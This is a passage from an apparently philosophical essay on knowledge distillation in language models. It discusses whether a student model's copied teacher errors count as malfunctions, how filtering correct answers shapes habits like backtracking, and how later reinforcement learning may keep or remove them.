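| A plan to build a cheap problem-solver | Mistaken | Correct |
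| A plan to study the teacher's errors | Correct | Mistaken |

A defender of the copying view can say that a faithful copy of a defect is still a defect, as when a child inherits a faulty heart valve. The best reply is that the two misfires have different histories. If the teacher learned from rewards for right answers, multiplying on perimeter questions lowered its reward but persisted anyway. The student's training reinforced the same misfire, because the teacher wrote 6. This favours the matching view on any account based only on recent selection.

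But the matching view also implies that a student malfunctions whenever it improves on its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* notes that when teacher and student have the same architecture, the student often fails to match the teacher and performs better on new data. It would be odd to call all of that improvement malfunction. One can avoid this by separating the feature's function from its content. Its function may be to help match the teacher, while its content is "this question is about area", because it usually achieves the match by tracking area questions. The student's state would then be false even though it did what training selected it to do. This seems the most plausible description if tests show that the feature tracks area questions. If it tracks only the teacher's habits, including the misfires, its content is better described as "the teacher would multiply here",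 and the state is true.

### Filtering answers and training on outcomes

Developers often discard the teacher's wrong answers before they train the student. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), for example, kept 868 of a teacher's answers to 1,800 questions. This filter acts as one round of selection on the teacher's attempts, so the student's training depends on correctness. Suppose a teacher goes back after half of its errors, and succeeds 80% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. Among the correct answers, the share that go back is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. The student learns to go back more often than the teacher did because going back was associated with right answers.

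A filter that checks only part of a response can miss flaws in the rest. Suppose a teacher is asked for the perimeter of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 6, and multiplies the sides. The result, 18, happens to be correct, so the response passes and the student learns the faulty method. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), the filter for programming tasks ran only the code, but the student trained on the whole response, which sometimes included irrelevant text after a working program. *Recursive Offline Distillation* also tried keeping the teacher's wrong reasoning and adding a correction. For a rectangle with sides of 3 and 2, the student would learn to write "3 × 2 = 6" and then point out that this is the area.

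Filtering also selects for what worked for the teacher, which may not work for the student. Kim and colleagues used only correct solutions, and most of their students still did worse than before. Later reinforcement learning on the student's own answers would test whether going back helps the student. If a small student succeeds 30% of the time when it goes back and 40% when it carries on, this training will weaken the habit that the filter strengthened. If going back helps, training will maintain the habit for that reason, and even a modern-history theorist could then say that its function is to prevent wrong answers.

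A copied mistake can survive this stage if the student answers 6 on every attempt at the rectangle question, because there is then no better attempt to reward. Training on other questions might still remove the mistake. If it doesn't, the student needs to see the answer 10 from another source, perhaps a different teacher.
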